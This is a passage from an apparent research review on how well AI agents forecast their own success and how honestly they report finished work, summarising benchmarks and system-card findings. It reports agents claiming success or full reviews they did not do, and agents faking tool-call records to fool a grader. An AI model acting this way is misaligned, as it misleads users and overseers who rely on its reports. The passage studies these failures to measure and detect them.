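An agent's estimate of its chance of success can go out of date when it changes its approach. In *Last Step Matters* (August 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues had five open models answer hard research questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 for the estimate at the last step, but no more than 0.60 for the estimate at the halfway point. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, on average 8.5 times per run on the English web-browsing questions. An agent that is 30% confident in its current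 approach may be right about that approach and still succeed with the next one. The correlation between confidence and the final result was less than 0.15 before the last change of direction, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

The estimate at the last step worked far better for these research questions than reviews did for patches, probably because a researcher can check a candidate answer against every clue in the question, while a reviewer can't see the tests that determine whether a patch succeeds.

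### Looking for bugs before giving a number

An ordinary reviewer tends to collect reasons why a patch is right. Kaddour and colleagues tried to counter this by prompting the reviewer to look for problems, such as edge cases, failure modes and gaps. The reviewer had to explore the code and report any flaws it found before estimating the chance of success.

One patch to a library catalogue added a single line to make the program fetch a new field. The ordinary reviewer thought the change looked sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer with the new prompt followed the field through the program and found that a later function would leave it out of the output. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail. Reviews with the new prompt took 23 steps on average instead of 13, and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

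The prompt lowered the ECE for all three models, which could have happened in two ways. The reviewing models may have found real bugs and become less confident about bad patches in particular, which would improve discrimination. Or they may have lowered every estimate, which would improve the calibration of an overconfident model without helping anyone pick out the bad patches.

GPT's estimates fell by 0.11 for successful patches and 0.12 for failed ones, and its AUROC did not improve. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search, and needed no second review. Platt scaling does not change the ranking, however, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. From the scaled estimates, a developer could learn that about a third of GPT's patches work but could not reliably tell which ones.

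For the other two models, the bug search seemed to add information. Gemini's estimates fell by 0.18 for failed patches and 0.05 for successful ones, and Claude's fell by 0.16 and 0.08. The gap between failed and successful patches was not statistically significant for either model, so a larger test could still find that these models also just lowered their estimates by about the same amount for both.

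### Accepting or declining a job

Forecasts made before the work are useful mainly for deciding whether to attempt it. In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They warned the models in the prompt that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake." They also switched off hidden reasoning so that the models could not use it to solve a task before forecasting.

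Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, the model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. Correct code earned $1, wrong code cost $1, and declining cost nothing. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and it could still see the full history when deciding on later contracts. The researchers arranged the tasks so that the model could solve half of them on average.

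If a model accepts a share $a$ of the contracts it can fulfil and a share $b$ of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is

$$\tfrac12 a-\tfrac12 b$$

Accepting every contract earns nothing on average, and so does declining every contract. A model that accepts only the contracts it can fulfil would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. A model that accepts 70% of the contracts it can fulfil and 30% of the others would earn $0.20.

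Experience raised profits for some models but not others. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profit rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned more with experience. Their AUROC improved only slightly, so most of the gain came from declining the contracts to which they already gave the lowest chance of success. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after it had failed half the time.

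The researchers then asked whether poor forecasts or poor decisions were to blame. As with tool calls, a rational contractor acts only above some threshold of confidence, but here the threshold may depend on how much money it has already made. At the threshold it is indifferent between accepting and declining. If $p_T(w)$ is the threshold at wealth $w$ and $u$ is the value the contractor places on each level of wealth, then

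$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1)+\big(1-p_T(w)\big)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

A contractor that cares only about average profit accepts a job when its chance of success is above 50%. Suppose a contractor starts with nothing and accepts only when that chance is above 70%. Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ gives $u(-1)\approx-2.3$, so losing a dollar counts for about 2.3 times as much as gaining one.

For each model and level of wealth, Barkan and colleagues looked for the threshold that best explained the model's choices, and a threshold correctly predicted nearly all of them. The resulting values of $u$ always rose with wealth, as they should, and every model was averse to risk. The decisions were therefore approximately rational given the forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. If a model forecasts an 80% chance of success, its expected profit on a contract is $0.60. If the true chance is 50%, it will make nothing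 on average, even if its decision is rational given the forecast.

This evidence is limited because the model wrote its forecast and then its decision in a single reply, so the decision may follow the forecast simply because the forecast was already written. Also, except for small adjustments for two late additions, the tasks came from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Telling these groups apart should be easier than judging the borderline tasks that a real contractor would meet.

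### Newer models

More recent models still tend to overestimate their own performance. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, had time limits of 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 was an estimate of the best achievable result. There was no pass mark. After each run, the same model read the log and forecast its score on hidden test cases, with a range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time.

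All fourteen models overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. The least overconfident model overestimated by an average of 13 points, and the most overconfident, Gemini 4 Argon, by 40. The models' ranges contained the true score in only 55% of runs, and in 44% the true score fell below the range.

The models' main error was overestimating how well their solutions would work on new cases. Solutions scored 18 points higher on the cases the models could see than on the hidden ones, but the models expected a difference of only 5.5 points. In half of the runs, the models noted in the log that their solution might not generalise, yet their forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the rest.

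Some of the 21 points may come from how Cole and colleagues chose the tasks. They rejected any task on which a leading model already did well, and an agent that doesn't know this will tend to overestimate its chances. The forecasts were still useful for ranking attempts. Choosing the one with the highest forecast out of eight achieved 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one, while choosing by the score on the visible cases achieved 50%.

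Overconfidence isn't universal, however. *AgentTime* (October 2026) compared models' ratings of their own work on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, with their scores on its hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. Underrating is safer if a person checks doubtful work, but it would make the agent turn down contracts it could fulfil.

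Practice within a run may not help either. *The Little Scientist* (August 2026) had agents predict a range for each algorithm's score before testing it. Between 32% and 61% of the scores fell inside the range, depending on the version of the system. In all but one version, most of the misses were too low. The predictions never improved during a run, even though the agents had a history of their past predictions.

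Discrimination looks much better in a November 2026 test with simulated household tasks. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked eight current models to predict which of a task's requirements they would meet, and how confident they were that the prediction was exactly right. Confidence stated before the run had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87, well above the figures for SWE-bench Pro. But the 100 tasks ranged from simple movements such as waving to chores with several goals, so a model could score well just by recognising which tasks were complicated.

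The researchers also made some actions fail without an error message, for example by having the robot drop an object. Models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and then became more confident of finishing the task. Recalibration lowered the ECE of forecasts made before the run from 0.14–0.55 to 0.07–0.13, but it could not correct a model's mistaken belief that the robot had eaten the bread.

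### Training an agent to forecast its own failure

Agents may need training to make better forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (October 2026) trained agents to state, at every step, the chance that the run would eventually succeed. Earlier methods had mostly trained confidence in a single answer or step. That works poorly for long tasks, because many different next steps may be acceptable and only the final result determines whether the run succeeded.

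The agent writes its next action followed by a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. When the run ends, every step in it receives the outcome $Y$ as its label, and the agent earns a reward based on the Brier score:

$$r=1-(c-Y)^2$$

If the true chance of success at that point is $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$$

The agent's average score is highest when $c=p$, so the agent does best by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, stating 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while stating 0.9 scores 0.43.

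The training method, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. Hathidara added together two comparisons, one for whether the attempt succeeded and one for how good its confidence estimate was, so the agent continued to learn the task. A small extra term discouraged the agent from always stating a confidence of 0 or 1 or, in some versions, rewarded it for varying its estimates.

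### Separating foresight from easy tasks and long runs

Step-level AUROC can be high because the agent's confidence reflects how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or only how long the run has lasted. Failed runs tend to be long because the agent continues until it reaches a limit, so late steps come mostly from failures. An estimate that falls by a fixed amount at every step will therefore rank steps well without any assessment of the task or the attempt.

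Hathidara used several comparisons to separate these effects. Between-task AUROC averages the agent's confidence on each task and measures how well the agent ranks tasks. Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, so differences in task difficulty can't raise the score. A stricter version compares attempts only at the same step number, which also removes the effect of length. Using only the first three steps also limits that effect.

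The first tests used recorded runs of a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three text-based environments: household chores (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). Each task had only one run, so Hathidara could not compare runs of the same task. Hathidara instead measured how well step number and output length predicted success on their own, and how much of the trained confidence remained after removing their influence.

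| Environment | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | AUROC, step number and length only | AUROC, trained, with their influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In two of the three environments, step count and output length predicted success better than the trained agent's stated confidence. But the trained agent's confidence still carried some information in all three after the correction, whereas the untrained agent's was close to chance.

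Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live runs in ALFWorld, with four versions of the reward. Training raised the AUROC for the first three steps of a run from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. Training the agent only to write its confidence in the right format gave 0.71. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that belonged to successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The forecasts improved without lowering the agent's success rate, which was about 20% both before and after training.

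The ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because the failed runs were so much longer.

The gain in discrimination came from the agent recognising sooner which tasks it would fail, not which attempts at the same task would fail. Between-task AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, though the rise was statistically significant for only one version of the reward. Within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant change. Hathidara had chosen the within-task measure in advance as the main test, and no version passed it. The improvement would help a team decide which jobs to give the agent, but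 not which of three attempts at the same job to keep.

The result was more hopeful in TextWorld, where within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three. Every attempt at a task starts from the same situation, so the gain at the first step must come from the agent's judgement of its own first action. Hathidara found no gain over the whole run. The live tests in WebShop were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded there.

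*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), also published in October, uses the agent's mistaken forecasts differently, by counting attempts with a wrong prediction double in training. After each attempt, but before a program scores it, the model predicts success or failure or answers "unsure". By the end of training, the model's predictions of success on tool-use tasks were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 41% under the ordinary method.

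Giving extra weight to randomly chosen attempts already lowered the figure to 36%, so the forecasts themselves may have contributed little. The improvement may not even be in calibration. If a model always predicts success, its share of wrong predictions equals its failure rate, which falls whenever the model gets better at the task. With the new method, the share of wrong predictions among all attempts was also 34%, as it would be if the model still expected to succeed nearly every time.

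## What agents say when they report that a task is done

People usually read an agent's final message rather than ask for its chance of success. A message such as "Done. All tests pass" suggests near-certainty even though it gives no probability.

The message can mislead in two ways. After writing the login patch, the agent might say that all tests pass without having run them. If it did run them and they passed, the message is true, but the developer may still conclude too much from it, because passing tests don't guarantee that Ana can log in.

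How much a claim of success is worth depends on how often failed runs end with the same claim. Let $b$ be the base rate and $f$ the share of failed runs that end with a claim of success. If every successful run also ends with one, then

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{claim})=\frac{b}{b+(1-b)f}$$

An agent's claim of success proves that the run succeeded if failed runs never end with that claim, but it adds nothing to the base rate of success if they always do.

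### Comparing the claim with the system

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686, but the database has no record of a refund.

The larger of two data sets had 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program compared the final state of the system with the state the task required. Advani then sorted the 1,730 failures by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set", or "I cannot" and "unable". The agent clearly claimed success in 616 failures, admitted that it had not finished in 753, and was unclear in 361. Human labels for 200 of the messages matched the search results 91.5% of the time.

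| Type of customer service | Base rate of success | Failures with a success claim | Chance of success after a claim, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 45% | 89% |
| Retail | 78% | 47% | 88% |
| Telecom | 89% | 3% | 99.6% |

The last column, calculated from the formula, is an upper limit because it assumes that every successful run ended with a clear claim of success. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, which may have stopped agents from claiming success too early. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain had this feature.

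The share of failed tasks that models reported as successful ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. It often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The second data set came from AppWorld, where agents write code to use simulated apps for shopping, payments and music. At the end of a task, an agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Two of the four agent designs always recorded "success" when they finished. Advani excluded those two designs, along with runs that stopped without recording anything. In 75.8% of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agent recorded "success".

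The AppWorld models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, so current agents may have a different rate. But the figure illustrates that a claim of success can be weak evidence on hard tasks. If 40% of attempts succeeded, as with the 100 patches, a claim of success would raise the chance that an attempt had succeeded only to 47%.

### Claiming to have read every file

An agent may be unable to tell whether its work succeeded, but its record lists every file it opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's record shows it did not do. The paper's test, OverclaimBench, doesn't depend on whether the work was good or whether the agent meant to deceive.

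The test has five review tasks, including auditing the security of a billing service, checking 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. The files for each task fit within the models' context windows. The researchers also asked each agent to describe the scope of its review.

They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. An AI judge then sorted the reports on these incomplete reviews by whether the agent claimed to have read every file, didn't mention the missed files, or admitted missing them.

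| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these: claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
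| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Overall, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading because the agent either made a false claim or did not mention that the review was incomplete. Agents falsely claimed a full review 409 times and completed one 366 times. Even if they claimed a full review every time they completed one, only 47% of all their claims of a full review would have been true.

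The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents that cover more of the work report it more honestly. They ran six Claude and GPT models on the same tasks, 600 times with a ban on subagents (additional agents that take on parts of the work) and 600 times with an instruction to use them. Subagents raised the average share of files read from 87% to 97%, and the share of planted defects reported from 50% to 70%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of these with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%.

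Users would still receive fewer misleading reports with subagents, because more reviews would be complete. The share of all runs that ended with a misleading report fell from 46% to 30.5%. The reviews that remained incomplete may have had smaller gaps, so the rise from 81% to 94% doesn't necessarily mean that subagents make a model less honest. But covering more of the work did not lead agents to disclose what they had missed.

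These rates apply to long, demanding reviews. The researchers designed the tasks that way partly because simpler ones did not reliably cause overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. Gemini refused the three tasks that involved code, so its figures come from only 40 runs.

### Reports to real developers

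False or unsupported claims are also common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 37% of them, the agent made at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support.

The researchers separately studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated success. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the developer's proposed change still had conflicts. In another, the agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it.

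Both agents had done real work and run tests, but they claimed more than the tests could establish. Overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody challenges, since users are more likely to notice a broken feature than, say, a wrong explanation of its cause.

Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other conversations.

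Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a much lower rate. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards, and a system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model. In a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version, Anthropic found 16 (1.8%) in which the model reported work as done or verified when it was not. The model told one user that a rebuilt workflow was "verified end-to-end", but it had never run the workflow, which failed on the first try.

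The 1.8% and 37% figures differ at least partly because the researchers counted different things. Anthropic used an AI classifier to look for clear problems, including mistakes that a competent employee would not make. Yang and colleagues counted any false or unsupported claim about the work, including a wrong number of files.

### Describing a proposed change

On shared projects, an agent often reports its work in a pull request, a proposed code change with a written description. Other developers can review the change before merging it into the program. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents.

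| Agent | Style of description | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Headings and lists | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 0.9 hours |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 59.0% | 1.95 hours |
| Devin | Follows title conventions, few headings | 53.8% | 8.9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code samples | 43.0% | 13 hours |

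Watanabe and colleagues found that pull requests with more structured descriptions got faster responses and decisions. They stress that the study is observational and can't show that the descriptions caused the difference. Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists, but it also made smaller changes, which are easier to review. Its median time to a decision was 0.02 hours, little more than a minute, so many developers had probably decided to merge the code before the pull request existed.

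Reviewers' tone poorly predicted their decisions. Cursor received the highest proportion of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate. Only 7,408 of the pull requests (22%) received any reviewer comments. The researchers measured the style of the descriptions, not their accuracy, so it remains unknown whether reviewers treat an honest description differently from an inflated one.

### Whether training rewards looking finished

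Smyth and colleagues suggest that overclaiming comes from training. Developers improve a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that a grader scores highly. If the grader can't check all the work, an agent that reports skipping forty files may score lower than one that claims to have read everything. Claiming to have finished a long, tedious task also takes much less work than finishing it.

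They offer a second explanation in which the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough, agents may always have done the work they reported. An agent that had learned to finish tasks would then have received the same rewards as one that had learned to report that it had finished. The difference would appear only on harder tasks.

The researchers tested neither explanation. Some of the support they cite comes from OpenAI, whose o3 model made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks, rewarded them for admitting failure, and reported that this reduced the problem.

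But the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after that change, gave misleading reports on 94% of their incomplete reviews. An agent may learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have done.

Smyth and colleagues see a more direct example in a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents hacked Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. They expected the grader to inspect their records, so they tried ways of tampering with those records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The agents were trying to fool a grader, but the incident doesn't show that training taught them to do it.

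There is also indirect evidence that models think about how graders will judge them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model mentioned a grader in most of its long coding attempts at the start of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. The count excludes cases where the instructions had mentioned one. Anthropic believes that most of the counted cases involved no attempt to exploit the grader, and the rate hardly changed during this stage, so the link to overclaiming is weak.

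Anthropic's newer models report their work more honestly than its older ones, by the company's own measures. The company used a classifier to find training attempts in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On comparable tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% by Sonnet 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% by more recent models, and 0.18% by Mythos 5.1. It flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. In simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 also made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models.

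For Mythos 5, Anthropic tested honesty about unfinished work more directly. It gave models the record of a coding task with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked them to summarise the work. Some requests included wording that assumed success, such as "Looks like you did a great job!" A summary counted as dishonest if it did not mention the failures. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), 4.6% of Mythos 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8.

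The test may exaggerate how dishonest the older models were. Anthropic chose records in which the model that did the work later misled the user, and older models may resemble that model more closely. The records were also shorter than those of similar failures in real use.

A low rate on this test doesn't guarantee honest reports elsewhere. Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, gave misleading reports on 75% of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. A likely reason is that a failing test leaves an error message in the record, but to notice that it never opened a file, the agent has to compare what it read with the full list of files.

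### Asking another AI to check

A team could have another model read the record and judge whether the agent succeeded, instead of trusting the closing message. Advani tried this on the customer-service runs with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None had an AUROC above 0.64 for telling false successes from real ones. Giving the models the full task requirements did not raise their AUROC.

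The judges appeared to rely on confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher when the agent closed with a confident message than when it admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Sonnet 4.5's AUROC improved from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message.

AppWorld agents write no closing message, so the judges there saw only the agents' actions. They tended to treat a long, complicated series of actions as a sign of success. The judges' best AUROC, 0.54, is weaker evidence against them, though Advani cites it too, because that test compared false successes with admitted failures. Both groups had failed the task, so a perfect judge would have given them all the same low rating, for an AUROC of 0.5. The customer-service result is much stronger evidence against the judges.

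A simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in each run did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on customer-service tasks that were not in its training data. The AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained the classifier on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

In another comparison, each method flagged the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious. The classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%, but these figures exaggerate the difference between them. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. A perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could therefore have caught at most about 22% of the false successes.

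A newer model did much better at checking individual claims against the record. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports to developers. With no further guidance, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They then built FaithDetector, in which the same model looks for typical kinds of error and gives evidence for each judgement. This raised the figures to 87% and 91%.

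For example, one agent reported that a page had "infinite scroll", meaning that more items load automatically as the user scrolls. FaithDetector detected that the user had to press a "Load more" button, but the model without guidance missed this. FaithDetector was sometimes too strict. For instance, it rejected an agent's claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent had not checked afterwards. Its accuracy may also be lower by other people's standards, since the same team defined the kinds of error and labelled the reports.

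Even a perfect check of this kind would show only whether the record supports the report, not whether the work does what the developer wanted.

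## Estimating success from the record of a run

The record of a run shows how many steps the agent took, how long each one lasted and how often the agent changed course. It also includes the probability of every token if the model's provider releases these probabilities. A program can use this information to estimate the chance of success without asking the agent for a forecast.

### Why step confidences do not multiply

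One obvious way to estimate a run's chance of success is to estimate the chance that each step is right and multiply. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the run succeeds only if all ten are right. If errors are independent across steps, the run's chance of success is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

Now suppose another agent's errors always occur together. In 95% of runs it gets every step right, and in the other 5% it misunderstands the task and gets every step wrong. Each step is still right 95% of the time, but now 95% of runs succeed too. If instead no run ever contained more than one error, each of the ten steps would spoil a different 5% of runs, and only 50% would succeed. A rating of 95% is perfectly calibrated for every step in all three cases, so calibrated step ratings don't determine a run's chance of success.

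Multiplication does work if each number is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier steps were right. For the agent whose errors occur together, that chance is 95% at the first step and 100% at every later one, and the product is 95%. In their survey of agent uncertainty, Lin and colleagues use this to limit how wrong the simple product can be. If $p_k$ is the overall chance that step $k$ is right, $q_k$ is the chance given a clean record so far, and $R$ is the chance that a run of $T$ steps succeeds, then

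$$\Big|R-\prod_{k=1}^{T}p_k\Big|\le\sum_{k=2}^{T}|q_k-p_k|$$

The product's error is at most the sum of the amounts by which a clean record changes each later step's chance of success. In the example, a clean record raises nine steps from 95% to 100%, so the product can be off by at most 45 percentage points, and it is actually off by 35. If a clean record doesn't change the chance of success at any later step, the bound is zero and the product is exact.

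The researchers measured how strongly errors cluster in practice by running Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 512 times on the simulated household chores of ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps. A built-in expert planner can list the remaining work from any point, so they counted a step as wrong if it made that list longer. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of getting that far without a wrong step. The true figure was 62%, and the bound on the error was 23 points. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the true figure 27%, but the bound had grown to 76 points, too loose to be much use.

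The product of an agent's stated confidences in each step is too low when errors cluster and too high when the agent is overconfident about single steps. If an agent states 99% confidence in each of ten steps that are right 95% of the time, the product is 90%, but only 60% of runs succeed when errors are independent. On chains of four unrelated questions, Lin and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the products. In the one set of chains where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence shifted the product by 47 points and clustering by only 5.

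The product also treats every error as final. In ALFWorld, agents recovered in about 60% of the runs that contained a wrong step, meaning that the planner's list returned to its earlier length. Still, only 10% of all runs with a wrong step succeeded. The researchers attribute this to the steps spent on repairs, but harder tasks probably also produce more errors. The model's average confidence in its action at the first wrong step was 86%.

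Some estimators allow for recovery by describing a run as movement between a few states. Suppose that at each step an agent that is on track has a 20% chance of finishing and a 10% chance of getting stuck, while a stuck agent has a 20% chance of getting back on track and a 10% chance of failing for good. Otherwise the agent stays in its current state. The chances of eventual success, $r_1$ when on track and $r_2$ when stuck, satisfy

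$$r_1=0.2+0.1\,r_2+0.7\,r_1,\qquad r_2=0.2\,r_1+0.7\,r_2$$

which gives 86% and 57%. The result is only as good as the choice of states and the past runs that supply the rates.

### Calibration at every checkpoint

A forecast of the whole run avoids multiplication, but it can be accurate at one stage and badly wrong at another. Lin and colleagues propose recording estimates at checkpoints during each run and comparing each one with the run's final outcome. Their measure, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), is ordinary ECE computed over all these pairs.

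Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent always states a 50% chance of success. Of 100 runs, 60 succeed, so its early estimates are 10 points too low. By a later checkpoint, only 40 runs are still going and 10 of them will succeed, so its estimates are 25 points too high. When the two checkpoints are pooled, 70 of the 140 estimates come from successful runs. That is exactly 50%, so the TC-ECE is zero. The researchers therefore also report the signed gap between stated and actual success rates at each step.

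The evaluation includes a comparison that many others lack, a simple model that predicts success from the step number alone. This model must not use the total length of the run, which is unknown until the run ends. The table compares its predictions with the agent's stated chance of success and with the running product of the agent's step confidences. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and each run here is limited to six steps.

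| Task and model | Early gap | Late gap | AUROC, stated chance | AUROC, product of steps | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −10 points | +29 points | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −12 points | +42 points | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | +30 points | +83 points | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

All three models were far too confident late in their runs, when a monitor would most need a warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested on the same HotpotQA questions, was too confident throughout, by 25 points early on and 61 points at the 13 late checkpoints. It answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%), but its calibration error (TC-ECE) was about twice as high.

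On the household tasks, the step number did better than the stated chance on calibration, Brier score and AUROC, because failed runs again lasted longer. Runs on the easiest type of chore averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while runs on the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. On HotpotQA, most runs had about three steps, so the step number was little help in predicting success. Gemini's stated chance ranked the checkpoints significantly better than the step number did there. Qwen's ranked them only slightly better, and that difference could be random.

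Despite its AUROC of 0.77, the step number gives every run the same estimate at step 10, so a supervisor can't use it to choose which run to inspect. Its score comes from the effect of run length that Hathidara had to separate from foresight. The same effect raises the score of the product of step confidences, which shrinks with every step. Llama's 0.29, which is worse than guessing, may partly reflect the reverse pattern, in which confidence stays high or rises while the remaining runs become less likely to succeed.

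Recalibration did not fix the late errors. On HotpotQA, a single curve fitted to all the checkpoints lowered Qwen's TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama, the curve brought the TC-ECE to nearly zero by giving almost every checkpoint the same estimate. These results for long runs come from small models because the researchers tested Gemini only on the short questions.

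### Features from the whole run

An estimate can also combine many measurements. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) introduced Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which summarises the token probabilities from a finished run in 48 numbers.

| What the features describe | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Change between steps | 19 | Average rise or fall in token confidence; last step minus first step |
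| The first and last steps | 14 | Average token confidence in the last step |
| Steadiness | 10 | How much confidence varies among the tokens of a step |
| Size of the run | 5 | Number of steps; average tokens per step |

A logistic regression turns the features $x$ into a confidence estimate:

$$c=\sigma(w^\top x+b)$$

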